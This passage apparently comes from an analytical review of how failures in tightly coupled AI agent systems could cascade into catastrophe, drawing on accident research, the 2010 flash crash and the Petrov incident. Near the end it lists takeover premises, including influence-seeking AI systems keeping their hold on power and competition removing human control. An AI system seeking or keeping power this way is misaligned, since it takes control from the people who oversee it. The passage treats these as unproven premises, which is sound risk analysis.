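The case for highly reliable organisations has a different flaw. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues conclude that these systems are safe largely because they are loosely coupled, which supports Perrow. They also object to Roberts's test, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. An organisation that could fail at any second would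 pass this test even with one fatal accident a day, because it would have 86,400 chances to fail each day.

The two critiques come from largely the same team, so they count as one opinion, but they argue convincingly that engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Engineers can remove a hazard, separate parts or add slack, and they don't need to foresee every accident to do so. As Dulac and colleagues put it, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting all the ways it might sink.

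The same is true of AI agents. A company can put a delay, a spending limit or a stock of parts between one agent and the next. But Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so the competition in Critch's scenario would tend to remove them. Critch adds that people often patch the problems caused by tight connections with more tight connections. On this view, serious accidents are avoidable in principle, but only by accepting a loss of efficiency that competitors may refuse to accept.

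### From a local failure to a catastrophe

Several ordinary mechanisms stop local failures from spreading, and AI may weaken some of them. The table shows the evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Most errors die out | Mathematical models; logs of AI agents that recovered | How many errors people and agents catch in a crisis |
| Visible failures prompt correction | Accident investigations | Failures that look like success, or that managers deny |
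| Stocks, delays and manual work limit damage | Market crashes; studies of air traffic control | What happens when many suppliers fail at once |
| Shared models fail together | Controlled experiments, mostly on test questions | Whether real services would fail at the same moment |
| Speed outruns correction | Accident investigations; market crashes | Whether automatic halts would work across a whole economy |
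| Manual skill fades | Early signs among doctors | How fast it fades, and in which other jobs |

The evidence that most errors die out comes from normal conditions. In the branching model with three recipients, an error spreads to fewer recipients at each step, on average, when each catches it 70% of the time, and to more when each catches it 50% of the time. A crisis that overloaded reviewers could lower catch rates enough to make errors that would have died out spread instead. This is the simplest form of Christiano's cascade. It is plausible, but researchers would have to measure catch rates under stress to know whether a drop of that size is realistic.

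The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a good example of both amplification by machines and a simple control that worked. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. Hammond and colleagues cite later research that found the programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. Hadfield and Koh add that automated traders, who would normally buy when others sell, could bear less risk than traditional ones, so they could absorb less of the selling. Then an automatic halt stopped trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices recovered within the hour.

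Unlike a fall in market prices, deaths caused by an error can't be reversed. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Hammond and colleagues note that the operators had a minute to override the system but chose to trust it. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also had only minutes to decide what to do when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. A human check can therefore work even within minutes if the person has an independent reason to doubt the machine, though two cases can't show how often it does.

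Stocks protect people only if repairs finish before the stocks run out, and repairs can take longer when several systems fail together. Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for four days, and engineers normally restore a failed power supply in one. A software fault that cuts the power would not harm patients. But if the same fault also disables the phone network and the fuel supplier, repairs may take six days, leaving the hospital without power for the last two.

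Safeguards can share a weakness too. An automatic halt, a stock and a manual fallback may all depend on the same communications network. If so, like checkers that share a cause of error, they will fail together far more often than if their failures were independent. The five steps in the scenarios may also be linked, with a step becoming much more likely once the one before it has happened. Multiplying their separate probabilities could then give a number that is far too low.

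This reasoning makes it credible that an error in a shared AI system could cause a severe accident across many organisations. To get from there to a permanent catastrophe, the arguments need further premises that rest on scenarios alone:

- Accumulated damage would push society past a threshold beyond which it could not recover.
- Influence-seeking systems would keep their hold on power after a breakdown.
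- Competition would go on removing human control even when everyone could see that the result threatened their survival.

The flash war scenario is an exception because it requires none of these. Its main premise is that a government would let an unconfirmed warning trigger an all-out attack, and governments can refuse to do that.

Researchers can't test a global collapse, but they could test some of the earlier steps. A hospital, bank or factory could switch off its AI agents for a day, with people standing by, and record how much of the work its staff can still do. Repeating this every year would show whether staff are losing their manual skills. The exercise would still be easier than a real crisis, because the organisation's suppliers would be working normally and could help.
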